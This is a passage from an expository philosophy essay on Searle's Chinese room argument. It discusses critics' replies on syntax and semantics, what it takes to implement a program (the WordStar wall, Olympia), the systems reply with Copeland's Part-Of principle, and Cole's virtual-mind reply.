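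Rapaport's account is so neat that he can seem to have only redefined the terms. A link between two symbols gives the first a meaning only if the second already has one, and Searle would deny that it does. Jahren (1990), in *Can semantics be syntactic?*, defended Searle along these lines, arguing that Rapaport's case convinces only because it assumes the foundations of strong AI. The Churchlands made the same kind of complaint about Searle, and each side does assume what the other wants it to prove.

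Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that if the meaning of a word depends on the whole network around it, then two people whose beliefs differ at all will mean different things by every word, and neither can understand the other. Rapaport (2003), in *What Did You Mean by That?*, replied that people negotiate meanings as they talk. This describes well what happens when two speakers notice a misunderstanding, but it is less clear whether negotiation gives them the same meaning or only two meanings close enough for the conversation to go on.

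I think the railway example points to the hardest problem for theories of this kind. More rules and connections will exclude many rival readings, because a story about trains stops making sense when the questions are about ketchup. But it is not obvious that relations among symbols could ever leave only one reading. Wakefield rejects some of the usual objections to computational theories of meaning, but he thinks this indeterminacy is a serious defect in them.

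### Brains cause minds

The remaining premise is that brains cause minds. Searle meant that processes among neurons cause every mental state, from thirst to thoughts about mathematics. In his example, a peptide called angiotensin II makes certain neurons fire in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, and the firing causes some kinds of thirst. From this premise and his conclusion about programs, Searle drew three more conclusions:

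- Anything else that causes minds must have causal powers at least equivalent to the brain's.
- An artificial brain would have to duplicate those powers, and could not do so just by running a program.
- Human brains do not produce minds solely by running a program.

Only the claim about equivalent powers follows from the new premise alone. The other two also depend on the conclusion that programs are not enough, so any doubt about the syntax premise applies to them too.

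Searle regarded the claim about equivalent powers as trivial. In 1984 he compared it to saying that if a petrol engine drives a car at seventy-five miles an hour, a diesel engine that does the same must have at least as much power, though it need not burn petrol. He also imagined Martians who have mental states but only green slime in their heads. The slime would need powers equal to a human brain's, whatever its chemistry. On this reading, a silicon system needs the power to produce a mind, but Searle does not explain how its designers could give it that power or check that they had succeeded.

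The Churchlands asked Searle which of the brain's powers he meant. They pointed out that brains also smell bad when they rot, but an artificial brain need not do so, just as a flying machine need not lay eggs. They thought that only experiment could reveal which powers matter, and doubted that biochemistry was among them. Carver Mead and his colleagues at the California Institute of Technology had built an artificial retina and an artificial cochlea, the inner ear's sound detector, out of electronic circuits. The chips responded to real light and sound in real time, and their output was very similar to that of a cat's retina and a barn owl's cochlea. The Churchlands admitted that the artificial retina could not see anything, because it was not connected to a brain. Mead's work therefore shows that silicon can perform some of a nervous system's tasks, which Searle had never denied.

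Searle and his critics disagree about why the brain can produce a mind. Steven Pinker attributes the brain's causal powers to patterns of connection that carry out the right information processing. If he is right, a silicon device with the same patterns has equivalent powers, and a functionalist can accept Searle's claim about causal powers without abandoning functionalism. Searle thought that such a device might only simulate a mind. He wrote that you cannot run a car on a computer simulation of burning gasoline or digest a pizza with a program that simulates digestion. He is right about these cases, but a simulated adding machine gives the same sums as a real one. His comparison works only if understanding is more like digestion than addition, which computationalists deny.

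Searle also used his claim about causal powers to answer what he called the many-mansions reply, which he had heard at Berkeley. Its proponents accept everything he says about existing computers, but argue that if a mind requires certain causal processes, engineers will eventually build devices that have them, and those devices will be artificial intelligence. Searle objected only that this trivializes strong AI by redefining it as whatever artificially produces cognition. The original thesis, that mental processes are computational processes over formally defined elements, interested him because it was precise, and the redefinition left him no such claim to test.

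The reply fails as a defense of strong AI because it gives up the idea that the program is what matters. But engineers who want to build a thinking machine do not need that idea, and Searle never denied that they might succeed.

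## What it takes for something to run a program

Chalmers's parody of Searle's move from programs to running programs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, runs roughly as follows:

1. Recipes are syntactic.
2. Syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness.
3. Cakes are crumbly.
4. Therefore, following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

The recipe argument's premises are about as good as Searle's, but its conclusion is false, since people make cakes by following recipes every day. The mistake is in the last line, which switches from the recipe itself to the act of following it. Likewise, a computer running Dennett's program can add, even though the program can't add while it sits on a shelf.

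Searle can fairly answer that cakes are crumbly because of the flour and butter, and that a cook who went through the same steps with sand and glue would not get a cake. He likewise thinks that minds depend on what brains are made of, or at least on what that material can do. But this claim about minds does not follow from the fact that programs are syntactic. If it did, the same reasoning would show that no machine can add.

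In Dennett's restatement, which avoids the word "syntax", Searle holds that nobody can give an object the power to cause mental phenomena merely by changing which of its states lead to which others. Dennett believes that such a change is exactly what could give something a mind, but he doubts that the right sorts of programs can run on anything but organic brains.

The room makes the word "syntax" seem more natural than it is, because the operator looks at shapes and consults rules about them. Nothing inside an electronic computer does this. One voltage causes another, and people find it useful to describe the voltages as ones and zeros. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that one could describe a toaster in the same way, as a device that rewrites light squares as dark ones, without wondering how syntax could produce toast. So if a computer's states have meanings, those meanings must come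 from the machine's causal connections.

Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, thought that these connections already give a program a "toehold in semantics", because a program makes a machine do things. An instruction to copy a symbol, for example, is tied to the act of copying. John Haugeland went further and argued that we can make sense of a processor as executing a program only if we take it to respond to the instructions as meaningful. This is a very small step toward understanding, since a key also makes a lock do something, and few people would say that the lock understands the key. Even if the instruction to copy does mean "copy", we can't infer from that whether the symbols the machine copies mean "hamburger".

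### The wall and the word processor

The Chinese room was meant to show that a program's syntax does not give it a semantics. Searle had assumed it was simply a fact that a computer has a syntax. In the 1990s he denied this too, and said he should have seen the problem ten years earlier. In his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he argued that something is a computer only relative to an observer who treats its physical states as symbols.

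Searle began with the idea that a computer can be made of anything. Ned Block had described logic gates built from cats, mice and cheese, and Zenon Pylyshyn had imagined a flock of pigeons trained to peck as a Turing machine. Unlike a carburetor, which has to produce a particular physical effect, a computer only needs states that someone can count as zeros and ones. Searle concluded that on the usual definition everything is a computer. He argued that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word-processing program, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would, on this view, be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

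Hilary Putnam had published a proof of a similar claim in 1988. According to Shagrir, Putnam claimed that every ordinary open system, meaning one exposed to outside influences, realizes every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed number of states and rules for moving between them.

A coin-operated turnstile is a simple example, with two states and four rules. If it is locked, a coin unlocks it and a push leaves it locked. If it is unlocked, a push locks it and a coin leaves it unlocked. Suppose one customer pays and walks through, and then another pays, all within three minutes. During that time, the molecules in a nearby wall pass through four exact arrangements, w1 to w4, which all differ because a wall is always warming, cooling or shaking a little.

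| Time | What has just happened to the turnstile | Turnstile's state | Wall's state | Label for the wall's state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Nothing yet | Locked | w1 | "Locked" |
| 12:01 | A coin | Unlocked | w2 | "Unlocked" |
| 12:02 | A push | Locked | w3 | "Locked" |
| 12:03 | A coin | Unlocked | w4 | "Unlocked" |

The match depends on the labels in the last column, where "locked" means "w1 or w3" and "unlocked" means "w2 or w4". With these labels, the wall goes from locked to unlocked and back exactly as the turnstile does. The wall's physics also ensures that each state causes the next. Nothing about the wall made it suitable, and different labels would match it to a traffic light. WordStar has vastly more states than a turnstile, but its labels can be made the same way, by recording the program's states as it runs, listing the wall's states over the same period, and pairing them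 off.

### What would have happened otherwise

The table covers only what happened. If the first customer had pushed the turnstile instead of paying, the turnstile would have stayed locked. The wall would still have gone into w2, which is labeled "unlocked", because pushing the turnstile doesn't affect the wall. The run used only two of the turnstile's four rules, and the wall, as labeled, would not follow the other two.

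Chalmers, Block, Haugeland and Georges Rey all answered Searle along these lines. They hold that to run a program, a system must satisfy the program's counterfactuals, which are statements about what the system would have done if its input or state had been different. Block concluded that it is not simply up to us whether something is a computer. Rey added that the match between program and machine must be causal as well as structural. Haugeland required a process that reliably writes symbols and can later retrieve them, which no chance pattern in a wall can do. By these standards, the wall is not running WordStar, because typing on it does not produce letters and it has no place where a stored document could be found and changed.

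A labeler can get around a simple version of this requirement. Suppose someone attaches a paper strip to the wall, along with a device that records every coin and push on it in order. Each possible history of inputs now leaves the wall and strip in a different state, and the labeler can call that state "unlocked" if the last entry is a coin and "locked" if it is a push. All four rules then hold, even for inputs that never came. This hardly matters for a turnstile, since the wall and strip do keep track of what a turnstile keeps track of. But the same method would let a mere record of inputs count as running a far more complicated program.

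Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, held that Putnam's argument fails but agreed that it showed the need for a better account of implementation. His account uses automata whose states have many parts, and each part must have its own counterpart in the physical system. A wall running WordStar would need a separate region for every item in the program's memory, and each region would have to change in response to the others as the program requires. Very few objects meet that condition. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, argued that the account is not general enough and does not block the arguments of Putnam and Searle.

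Searle had expected a reply of this kind. He accepted that a tighter definition of computation, which mentioned causal relations among a program's states, could probably keep walls from counting as computers. But he thought this did not solve the deeper problem. He wrote that we might discover a natural object shaped like a chair, but not that it was functioning as a chair unless somebody used it as one. Similarly, we might discover events in a brain with the same pattern as a running program, but they would be a computation only if someone interpreted them as one. He was more cautious in The New York Review of Books, where he said that nobody had yet given a clear sense to the question of whether brains are intrinsically computers, though somebody might.

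One physical system can implement more than one computation. Block's electrical gates work at 4 volts and 7 volts, and which voltage counts as a 1 is only a convention. If 7 volts is a 1, a gate that puts out 7 volts only when both of its inputs are at 7 computes "and", because it gives a 1 only for two 1s. If 4 volts is a 1, the same gate computes "or", because one input at 4 volts is enough to bring the output down to 4. Both descriptions are correct for every possible input, so both meet the counterfactual requirement. Shagrir argues that the possibility of implementing several automata at once threatens the view that the right computational organization is enough for a mind, because that view might then imply that one physical system has several different minds.

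Still, only the labels are a matter of convention. Whatever we call the two voltages, the gate puts out 4 volts when either input is at 4. A functionalist needs facts of this sort, not the labels. Searle allowed that such patterns could be discovered but said they explain nothing, because the physical medium does all the causing. He saw the difficulty himself when he asked why people explain the result of a keypress by saying that the machine is running the text editor vi rather than emacs. He compared this to explaining a book's opening remarks on happy families by saying that it is *Anna Karenina*. But a novel has the same words however one reads it, whereas an editor responds differently to different keys, and if we know which editor is running, we also know how it would have responded to the others.

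Searle's new argument is also hard to reconcile with his old one. If syntax exists only relative to an observer, then a computer is a physical system that somebody finds it useful to describe syntactically, not "only syntax". A premise about what syntax can or cannot do therefore doesn't settle what that system can do.

### Olympia

Requiring the right counterfactuals rules out the wall, but it raises the question of why a mind should depend on what a machine would have done in circumstances that never arose. Tim Maudlin pressed this question in his 1989 paper "Computation and Consciousness" to challenge the claim that running a program could be enough for conscious experience. He imagined a machine called Olympia that implements a Turing machine by moving water between buckets.

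Maudlin designs Olympia in two stages. He first takes a program and one particular input, works out in advance every change in the run, and builds a simple device that makes just those changes in order. This device is not running the program, since it would make the same changes whatever its input. Maudlin then attaches spare machinery that takes over if the input differs from the expected one. Olympia as a whole does what the program requires for every input, so it satisfies the counterfactuals, but the spare machinery never moves when the expected input arrives.

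If it is then disconnected, the same water flows into the same buckets in the same order, but Olympia is no longer running the program. If running the program made her conscious, she has lost consciousness although nothing that happens in her has changed. Maudlin found this unbelievable. A computationalist could avoid it by dropping the counterfactual requirement, but then the wall would again count as running a program. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, builds on this second problem. He argues that, over a limited period, every open system goes through the trace of any given automaton's run on a fixed input, meaning the sequence of states the automaton actually passes through. The wall in the table has the turnstile's trace in this sense.

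Olympia is more troubling for a theory of consciousness than for a theory of understanding. A tourist who has memorized one Chinese sentence may answer one question just as a native speaker would, and the two differ largely in how they would have answered other questions. Understanding a language is an ability, and two things can differ in their abilities while doing exactly the same thing, like two parked cars when only one has an engine. So it is not strange that disconnecting Olympia's spare parts would remove an ability. This answer is less satisfying for anyone who accepts Searle's later view that understanding must involve states that are at least potentially conscious.

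### Whether the operator runs the program

In 1980 Fodor conceded that running the brain's program is not enough by itself for having the brain's beliefs. By 1991, in "Yin and Yang in the Chinese Room", he doubted that the operator was running it at all. He proposed that a system implements a program only if each symbol is the immediate cause of its effect. The character 吃 does not directly cause the operator with the four-rule rulebook to write anything, because he first looks at it, reads a rule and decides to comply. On Fodor's definition the room is therefore not a Turing machine and does not run what a Chinese speaker's brain runs, so its failure to understand is irrelevant.

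Fodor was claiming that the man fails to implement the steps of the program precisely because he sets out to implement them. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate criticism he had met, and complained that Fodor gave no argument for it. Searle believed nearly the opposite. In his presidential address, he said that a person working through a program by hand actually follows its rules, and that following them explains what the person does, while an electronic computer is only built to behave as if it were following them.

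Searle has the stronger case in this exchange. The computer scientist John McCarthy, in his *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1990), remarked that a man who had memorized the rules would be doing what computers do all the time, which is running an interpreter. An interpreter is a program that reads another program's instructions and carries them out, so it too stands between a symbol and its effect. If an intermediary of this kind meant that a program was not really running, much ordinary software would not be running on the machines that run it. The operator also meets the counterfactual requirement, provided he is as careful as Searle supposes. And a functionalist who says that the material does not matter needs a reason to make an exception for a man.

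Sprevak (2007), in *Chinese Rooms and Program Portability*, raises a subtler doubt about Searle's assumption that the operator can run any program a believer in strong AI picks. He argues that Searle based this assumption on the Church–Turing thesis and that the thesis does not justify it. As Searle explains the thesis, for every algorithm there is some Turing machine that can carry it out. Turing also proved that a universal machine, such as his man with paper and pencil, can simulate all the others.

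But simulating a machine is not obviously the same as running its program. One person may work out six times eight by repeated addition and another by looking it up in a table. They get the same answer by different procedures. Suppose the program for understanding Chinese requires a thousand processes to run at once and affect one another. The operator, who can carry out only one at a time, could calculate their results in turn and hand out the same answers, but he might then be running a different program. Filipovic (2017), in *Chinese room and program identity*, notes that Sprevak's criticism is unusual because Sprevak agrees with Searle that nothing in the room understands Chinese. Sprevak denies only that the room can run every program, so understanding might still consist in running one that the room cannot run. Petters raises a related doubt, arguing that the Church–Turing thesis does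 not apply to interactive systems and that claims about them need examining case by case.

The natural objection is that the operator could imitate the other machine step by step and run the program on the imitation. When a laptop imitates an old console in this way, people say that it is running the console's game. Sprevak considers and rejects several objections, but whether a program run on an imitation is the same program depends on how finely one distinguishes programs, and people ordinarily distinguish them loosely. His doubt is also of little help to Schank, because SAM ran on a 1970s computer that carried out one instruction after another, as a person with a pencil can.

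## The systems reply and the memorized rulebook

Even if the operator does run the program, he may be the wrong one to ask whether anything in the room understands Chinese. AI researchers made this objection so often that Searle called it "perhaps the most common reply". Its supporters grant that the operator understands nothing of the stories. But he is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored Chinese symbols, and they hold that the whole system understands. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this systems reply to Yale, but Searle labeled it "Berkeley".)

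The miniature rulebook shows why someone might look beyond the operator. After he applies the first rule to the angry customer's slip, his strip of paper reads 点来, and the answer depends on that strip. Suppose a second operator then replaces him. She has never seen the story, but she can check the strip for 吃, see that it isn't there, and hand out the correct answer. In a long conversation, the operators could change shifts every few minutes without the people outside noticing. None of the operators would have followed the whole conversation, even as a series of shapes. If anything in the room follows the conversation, it must be something that stays there when they leave.

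Georges Rey made the point in 1986 by comparing the operator to a computer's central processing unit (CPU), the component that fetches and carries out instructions. The same CPU can run a payroll program and then a chess program, and by itself it contains no information about restaurants. People who think a computer understands stories do not think the CPU alone understands them, so they have no reason to expect the operator to understand them.

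Margaret Boden accused Searle in 1988 of a category mistake, which means attributing something to the wrong kind of thing. She was criticizing a version of the thought experiment in which Searle sits inside a robot's head and acts as its brain. Searle credits this substitute brain with understanding English, but Boden held that even a real brain doesn't understand English. The person does, and the brain is the causal basis of that person's intelligence. She also pointed out that the operator is a conscious agent, unlike a CPU, so readers easily take the operator's point of view and overlook the system as a whole.

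Boden's charge is more useful for criticizing Searle than for showing that the room understands Chinese. If only people understand things, anyone who thinks the room understands has to say what in it corresponds to a person. The operator is a person, but he doesn't understand Chinese, and it isn't obvious that he and his filing system together make up a second person.

In his 2002 version of the reply, John Haugeland objected that the room does not test a theory of mind on oneself, as Searle intended. Searle imagines consciously carrying out the steps that, according to the theory, are enough for another mind, but the theory does not predict that whoever carries them out will share that mind. Haugeland thought Searle had confused two levels of description. A chess program can be described as threatening a queen or as comparing numbers. Someone who works through the numbers by hand may see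 no threat, but the queen is still in danger. Searle could answer that the danger exists only for people who read the numbers as chess, so the comparison will not persuade him. It does explain why a believer in strong AI should expect the operator not to understand Chinese.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on AI, went further and argued that any system that appears to understand Chinese must understand it, and that Searle contradicts himself by describing a machine that speaks the language without understanding it. This is the weakest form of the systems reply because it treats good answers as proof of understanding, which is the assumption Searle designed the room to challenge.

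### The operator leaves the room

Searle answered by getting rid of everything except the man. The operator memorizes the rules and the stored symbols and does all the calculations in his head. He no longer needs the room and can work outdoors. Searle then argued as follows:

1. The operator now contains the whole system, since "there isn't anything in the system that isn't in him".
2. He still understands no Chinese.
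3. The system is only a part of him, so it does not understand Chinese either.

Anyone could try this with the miniature rulebook, which takes a few minutes to learn. A stranger in a park hands the operator the angry customer's slip and the question 吃了吗. He pictures the card, works out what would be on the strip, and writes 没吃. If a friend then asks him in English whether the man ate his hamburger, he won't know which man she means.

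Restrepo, in *Computers, Persons, and the Chinese Room. Part 2*, disputes the second step. Like Searle, he thinks the person's mental states are what matter. But he puts the man through hypothetical psychological tests and harder Turing tests, and argues that the results support the view that the man does understand Chinese. Anyone who accepts this has to explain why, in the park scene, the man doesn't know that hamburgers came up when he has just answered a question about one. Searle granted from the start that the man can give good answers in Chinese.

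Most critics accept the second step and attack the third. The third step would hold if the man and the system were the same thing, because one thing cannot both understand Chinese and fail to understand it. The Stanford Encyclopedia presents Searle's answer this way, describing the man as becoming the entire system. But the man speaks English and the system does not. He also existed before he memorized the rules and would still exist if he forgot them. Searle himself describes the system as part of the man, so he needs a principle for inferring what the man's parts lack from what the man lacks.

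Searle's memorized-rulebook argument is valid if we add the premise that if a person cannot do something, no part of that person can do it. Copeland calls this the "Part-Of" principle in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*. Without it, the argument has a gap like the one in Searle's original argument, except that the inference now runs from the whole to the part rather than from the part to the whole.

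| | In the room | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| How man and system are related | The man is part of the system | The system is part of the man |
| What Searle needs to assume | If a part does not understand, neither does the whole | If the whole does not understand, neither does any part |
| A similar inference that fails | The cleaner has never sold pyjamas to Korea, so his company hasn't either | The car is not round, so its wheels aren't either |

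The cleaner is Copeland's example. The wheels show only that some properties of parts do not belong to the whole, and Searle could say that mental abilities are different. Copeland therefore looked for a case involving an intellectual ability.

In his story, fanatical AI researchers kidnap a man, strap him to a surgical couch and imprint a program on a small area of his cortex, the outer layer of the brain. They do not remove or damage any tissue, and the cortex has so much spare capacity that the man keeps all his faculties. The program proves theorems of tense logic, the branch of logic that deals with past and future. One simple theorem is that if it is raining now, it will always be true that it has rained. The man sees the formulas and the program's results on a screen, but they mean nothing to him. Part of him can prove theorems that he cannot.

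Elsewhere, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Copeland suggested in 2002 that modules in ordinary brains solve tensor equations, which relate quantities that have many components, when people catch cricket balls. If so, any fielder who is bad at mathematics is a counterexample to the principle, and the kidnapping story is unnecessary. But a ball in flight also moves as the equations describe without solving them, and a skeptic can say the same about the fielder's brain. The kidnapped man is the better example because his cortex produces actual proofs.

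Searle might answer that the man can now prove theorems in tense logic, since a part of him can. Copeland thinks this answer would undermine Searle's own argument. The man would sincerely deny that he can prove such theorems. If we can dismiss his denial, we can also dismiss the operator's denial that he understands Chinese, which Searle's argument requires us to accept.

The other way out is to restrict the principle to understanding, on the grounds that something can prove theorems mindlessly. Copeland doubts that this will work. He argues that the principle fails whenever a part of someone can do something and its results go directly to the outside world, and he sees no reason why understanding should be an exception. He imagines the researchers getting the man's liver to emulate a brain. Searle also can't say that only whole persons understand anything, because he once wrote, in reply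 to Dennett, that he saw nothing odd in saying that his brain understands English or that his stomach digests pizza.

The liver is a poor example if "emulate" means running a program, because Searle would deny that a liver with a program understands anything. A living brain is a better example. Suppose surgeons grow a second human brain in the man's abdomen, connect it to a camera, a microphone and a keyboard, and teach it Chinese. It has the causal powers that Searle considers necessary, so he should agree that it understands Chinese, although the man doesn't. If the second brain is part of the man, the principle is false even for understanding. If it is inside him without being part of him, Searle has to show that the same isn't true of the memorized system. Some of his critics believe that two persons would share the operator's head.

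Damper finds Copeland's kidnapping story wildly imaginative and totally implausible, and agrees with the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who dismissed such stories as "heroics". But Searle's own story, in which a man memorizes a program for fluent conversation and runs it in his head, is implausible too. A general principle also has to hold in strange cases, so counterexamples to the Part-Of principle count even if they would be hard to arrange.

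### Bits of paper, stomachs and thermostats

Searle wrote that he felt embarrassed to give even the memorization answer because he found the systems reply so implausible. He found it hard to imagine how anyone not in the grip of an ideology could believe that, although a person understands no Chinese, the person and some bits of paper together might understand it.

Searle's word "conjunction" suggests that the man and the paper are just a collection of parts. Defenders of the systems reply mean the man and the paper at work, with each step depending on earlier ones. An engine can likewise move a car, although a box of its parts cannot. The comparison is limited because a mechanic can explain how an engine's parts produce motion, while nobody can explain how rules and paper would produce understanding. Searle could not explain how neurons produce it either, but people already know that brains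 understand things, which they don't know about rooms.

Searle also argued that the reply has absurd consequences. If input, output and a program in between are grounds for attributing understanding, then organs such as the stomach, heart and liver will qualify. At some level of description the stomach processes information, and Searle thought it runs any number of programs. He expected critics to object that the stomach takes in food while the Chinese system takes in information. He answered that, from the operator's point of view, there is no information in the Chinese either. Only the programmers and the people reading the answers see any, and they could treat the contents of the stomach as information too.

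But believers in strong AI attribute understanding to whatever runs the right program, and a stomach doesn't run it: given a slip of paper that reads 吃了吗, it digests the paper and gives no answer. Someone could label the stomach's states to match a program for Chinese, but the counterfactual requirement that rules out the wall as a word processor also rules out the stomach. Searle's objection succeeds against people who think any program is enough for a mind. Others still have to say which programs are the right ones, and if they choose those that pass the Turing test, they return to Kurzweil's position.

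The thermostat example came from John McCarthy, who wrote in 1979 that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs". Searle thought this view would be fatal to strong AI as a science of the mind. He argued that such a science has to explain what distinguishes minds from everything else, which it cannot do if most machines have beliefs. The distinction must also be intrinsic to the things being classified, or people could count hurricanes as mental if they liked. Searle started from the premise that humans have beliefs and thermostats do not, and held that any theory that implies otherwise is false. He asked his readers to think for one minute about what it would take for the "hunk of metal on the wall" to have real beliefs. Its beliefs would need a definite content that could fit the world or fail to, and they could be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic, rational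 or superstitious.

The systems reply doesn't depend on McCarthy's view that thermostats have beliefs. One can hold that the room understands without attributing any mental states to a thermostat, just as one can think that dogs have beliefs but ferns don't. Searle's list helps to draw the line. A simple thermostat switches the heating on or off, and nothing in it could make the difference between a hesitant belief that it is cold and a dogmatic one. A system that conversed like a native speaker would hesitate over some questions and insist on its answers to others, and something in it would have to account for that. Searle would deny that the hesitation was real, but he would need a further argument, because the thermostat was an easy case for lack of complexity, and this system would have much of the complexity that the thermostat lacks.

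### The burden of proof

Searle's other complaint, to which Kurzweil has no good answer, was that the systems reply "begs the question by insisting without argument that the system must understand Chinese". Searle thought his critics' only grounds for this were that the system passes the Turing test, and he was disputing whether passing the test is enough.

Copeland agrees with Searle that the systems reply begs the question. He objects only to Searle's logic, which he can do without showing that any program understands, and he believes that Schank's program SAM did not understand its stories. Damper thinks that distinguishing Copeland's objection from the systems reply achieves little, because a critic who says only that the system could understand has already made Copeland's point. Damper is right that the systems reply can take this cautious form, but many of its supporters put it less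 cautiously. Searle's complaint that the reply begs the question is fair only against those who said that the system does understand.

Searle set out to refute strong AI for every possible program, so he has to rule out understanding in the system as well as in the operator. He tried to do this with the memorized rulebook, but that attempt fails unless he can support the Part-Of principle. Damper says that many people in AI, perhaps most, consider the systems reply decisive. It may be decisive against Searle's proof, but anyone who claims that a program such as SAM understands stories still needs evidence, which a flaw in Searle's argument does not provide.

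Harnad took Searle's side. In 1989, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he said the issue was whether the program itself can understand, and judged that Searle's argument looks valid and certainly works against the systems reply. By 2002, Damper reports, he was calling the memorized version decisive. He described as ad hoc both the replies to it and the idea that some other arrangement of the operator's parts might understand. He said such speculations show only that the argument "is not a proof". Damper suspects that Searle's opponents would heartily agree on that point.

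Once Harnad concedes this, he is relying on a judgment about plausibility, which appears to depend on a link between understanding and consciousness that Searle also came to accept. If understanding Chinese involves a conscious experience, and the operator has no such experience, it may seem far-fetched that anything else in his head has one. But the operator can report only his own experiences. *Intentionality and Computationalism*, a reply to both Searle and Harnad, defends computationalism as a reasonable "working hypothesis" about brains and machines. This modest claim can withstand Searle's argument, since researchers may work with a hypothesis before anyone has proved it. The paper also defends the Turing test as an adequate test of intentionality, which is much harder to maintain against Searle without assuming he is wrong.

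Shaffer wanted a systems reply that did not beg the question. In the ordinary versions, some critics say that the operator does know Chinese in some sense, and others say that the room knows it even though he doesn't. Shaffer thinks both groups merely assert their view, on the grounds that the symbol handling has the same structure as a native speaker's. He claims only that syntax could possibly be sufficient for semantics, and his imagined world, with its special law of nature, is meant to support this weaker claim. He adds that emergent properties, such as liquidity, are familiar in the actual world. To repair his argument, Searle would have to show that emergent meaning is impossible, and Shaffer sees no contradiction in it.

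Nute (2011), in *A Logical Hole the Chinese Room Avoids*, answered that Searle's argument does not contain the error Shaffer alleged. Nute argued that Shaffer had misinterpreted the modal scope of a major premise, meaning the range of possible situations it covers.

Searle can accept that Shaffer's world is possible, since meaning there depends on the special law as well as the symbols. But if our world had such a law, a computer with a rich enough program would understand. Neither Searle nor Shaffer has shown whether our world has one.

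The philosopher Feng Shuyi (冯, 2020) reached a similar verdict on the exchange in *模态版中文屋论证研究*, a study of modal versions of the argument. Feng agrees that Shaffer misread the argument, but finds that neither Shaffer nor Nute gave enough reason to say whether it has the hole. Feng thinks that disputes about possibility often depend, as this one does, on modal premises that nobody can justify, and that arguing in this way has no practical value.

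## The virtual-mind reply

If only persons understand languages, as Boden held, then defenders of the systems reply have to say which person in the room understands Chinese. Supporters of the virtual-mind reply answer that running the program could create a new mind that would understand Chinese, distinct from both the operator and the whole system of operator, rulebook and paper. They call this mind virtual in the sense that a character in a video game is virtual. The character exists because a program is running, and it can have traits that the console lacks, such as being a fast runner or a poor shot.

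On this view, supporters of strong AI should have claimed only that running the program creates understanding, whoever has it, and not that the computer understands Chinese. This also affects Searle's argument about an operator who memorizes the rulebook. Searle argued that the system is then part of the man, so it can't understand what he doesn't. But a mind created by the man's calculations need not be part of him in the way his liver is, just as a waltz is not part of the pianist who plays it from memory.

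Marvin Minsky suggested a reply of this kind in 1980, as did Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher. Maudlin cited all three in his 1989 paper on Olympia, a machine made of water buckets. He wrote that Searle had "done nothing to discount the possibility of simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities", meaning separate minds that one physical system supports at the same time. The computer scientist Donald Perlis published a version in 1992 and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, said he took it from Maudlin. Chalmers defended another in 1996, describing the operator as a "demon" who merely passes causes along, so that the operator's own consciousness is irrelevant.

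The philosopher David Cole developed the reply in the most detail. In 1984 he compared the man with the memorized rulebook to a case of multiple personality, as Block also did in 1998. At a philosophy conference in New Orleans in April 1990, Rapaport gave a generally sympathetic commentary on Cole's arguments about personal identity, titled *Computer Processes and Virtual Persons*. Cole published the main arguments in 1991 and 1994.

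### Answers that are not the operator's

Cole complained that Searle says little about what the people outside the room talk about. Schank's programs answered a few questions about what a character in a story did in a restaurant, and anyone who had read the story would give much the same answers. But Searle meant his conclusion to cover programs that could pass the hardest Turing test, and people in real conversations ask each other about themselves. Cole's examples include "How tall are you?", "Where do you live?" and "What is your attitude toward Mao?"

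Suppose the operator is six feet tall. He receives a slip that reads 你多高 ("How tall are you?") and, following the program's rules, writes 一米六 ("one meter sixty"). He would have written the same thing if he had been a foot shorter. Cole argues that the operator's memories, opinions and personality don't influence the Chinese answers, although his industriousness does. If the program creates any understanding of Chinese, that understanding must therefore belong to someone else, whose beliefs and desires come from the program and its database. The operator would be ignorant of Chinese whether or not this other person existed, so his ignorance is not evidence that nobody in the room understands it.

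Cole then supposed that the same program also answers questions in Korean, and that the Korean answers express different memories and beliefs. If the operator answers English questions on his own behalf, the people outside might collect these replies:

| Question | English answer | Chinese answer | Korean answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How tall are you? | Six feet | One meter sixty | One meter seventy-five |
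| What did you have for breakfast? | Toast | Rice porridge | Nothing |
| Do you know Chinese? | No | Yes | No |
| Do you know Korean? | No | No | Yes |

Cole argued that the Chinese answerer and the Korean answerer cannot be the same mind, because one knows Korean and the other doesn't. The system can't be identical with both, since they would then be identical with each other. It could still be identical with one of them, but the same paper, rules and operator produce both sets of answers, so there is no reason to pick either. Cole concluded that minds are more abstract than the physical systems that realize them.

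This is a difficulty for the systems reply as well as for Searle, because anyone who attributes understanding to the whole system would have to say that it both knows Korean and does not. A defender of that reply could instead count the rules and records used for Chinese as one system and those used for Korean as another. The two systems would then share an operator, and the systems reply would differ little from the virtual-mind reply.

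### Characters without minds

Cole's reasoning shows that if there are minds behind the Chinese and Korean answers, there are two of them, but it cannot show that there are any. The same reasoning applies to fictional characters. Sherlock Holmes is a brilliant detective and Dr. Watson is not, so they are two characters, and neither is identical with the book that contains them. But nobody infers that the book contains two minds.

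The details in the table make this problem worse. Nobody in the room is one meter sixty tall or had porridge for breakfast. The Chinese answerer could have these traits only the way Holmes has an address in Baker Street. Cole can reply that the answerer merely believes she is one meter sixty, and that a real mind can have false beliefs. But Searle denies that there is anyone in the room to have the belief.

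The room still differs from a novel in an important way, because it can answer new questions. A reader cannot ask Holmes what he ate on a morning that Arthur Conan Doyle never described, but the people outside the room can ask about breakfast, return to the subject an hour later, and get consistent answers. Something in the room, such as a record of earlier answers, must account for this consistency.

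A bilingual swindler could be just as consistent. He might write to one victim in Chinese as a young widow and to another in Korean as a retired engineer, and give the characters detailed and conflicting pasts. Both characters would come from a single mind. The operator can't play the swindler's role, because he doesn't understand what he is writing. The programmers could, if they chose the widow's height and typed it in. But it becomes less plausible to treat them as the conversation's authors as it goes further beyond what they foresaw. A functionalist will say that a program able to keep up such a conversation has beliefs, because having beliefs consists in being organized in that way. Searle will deny this, and the number of characters doesn't show who is right.

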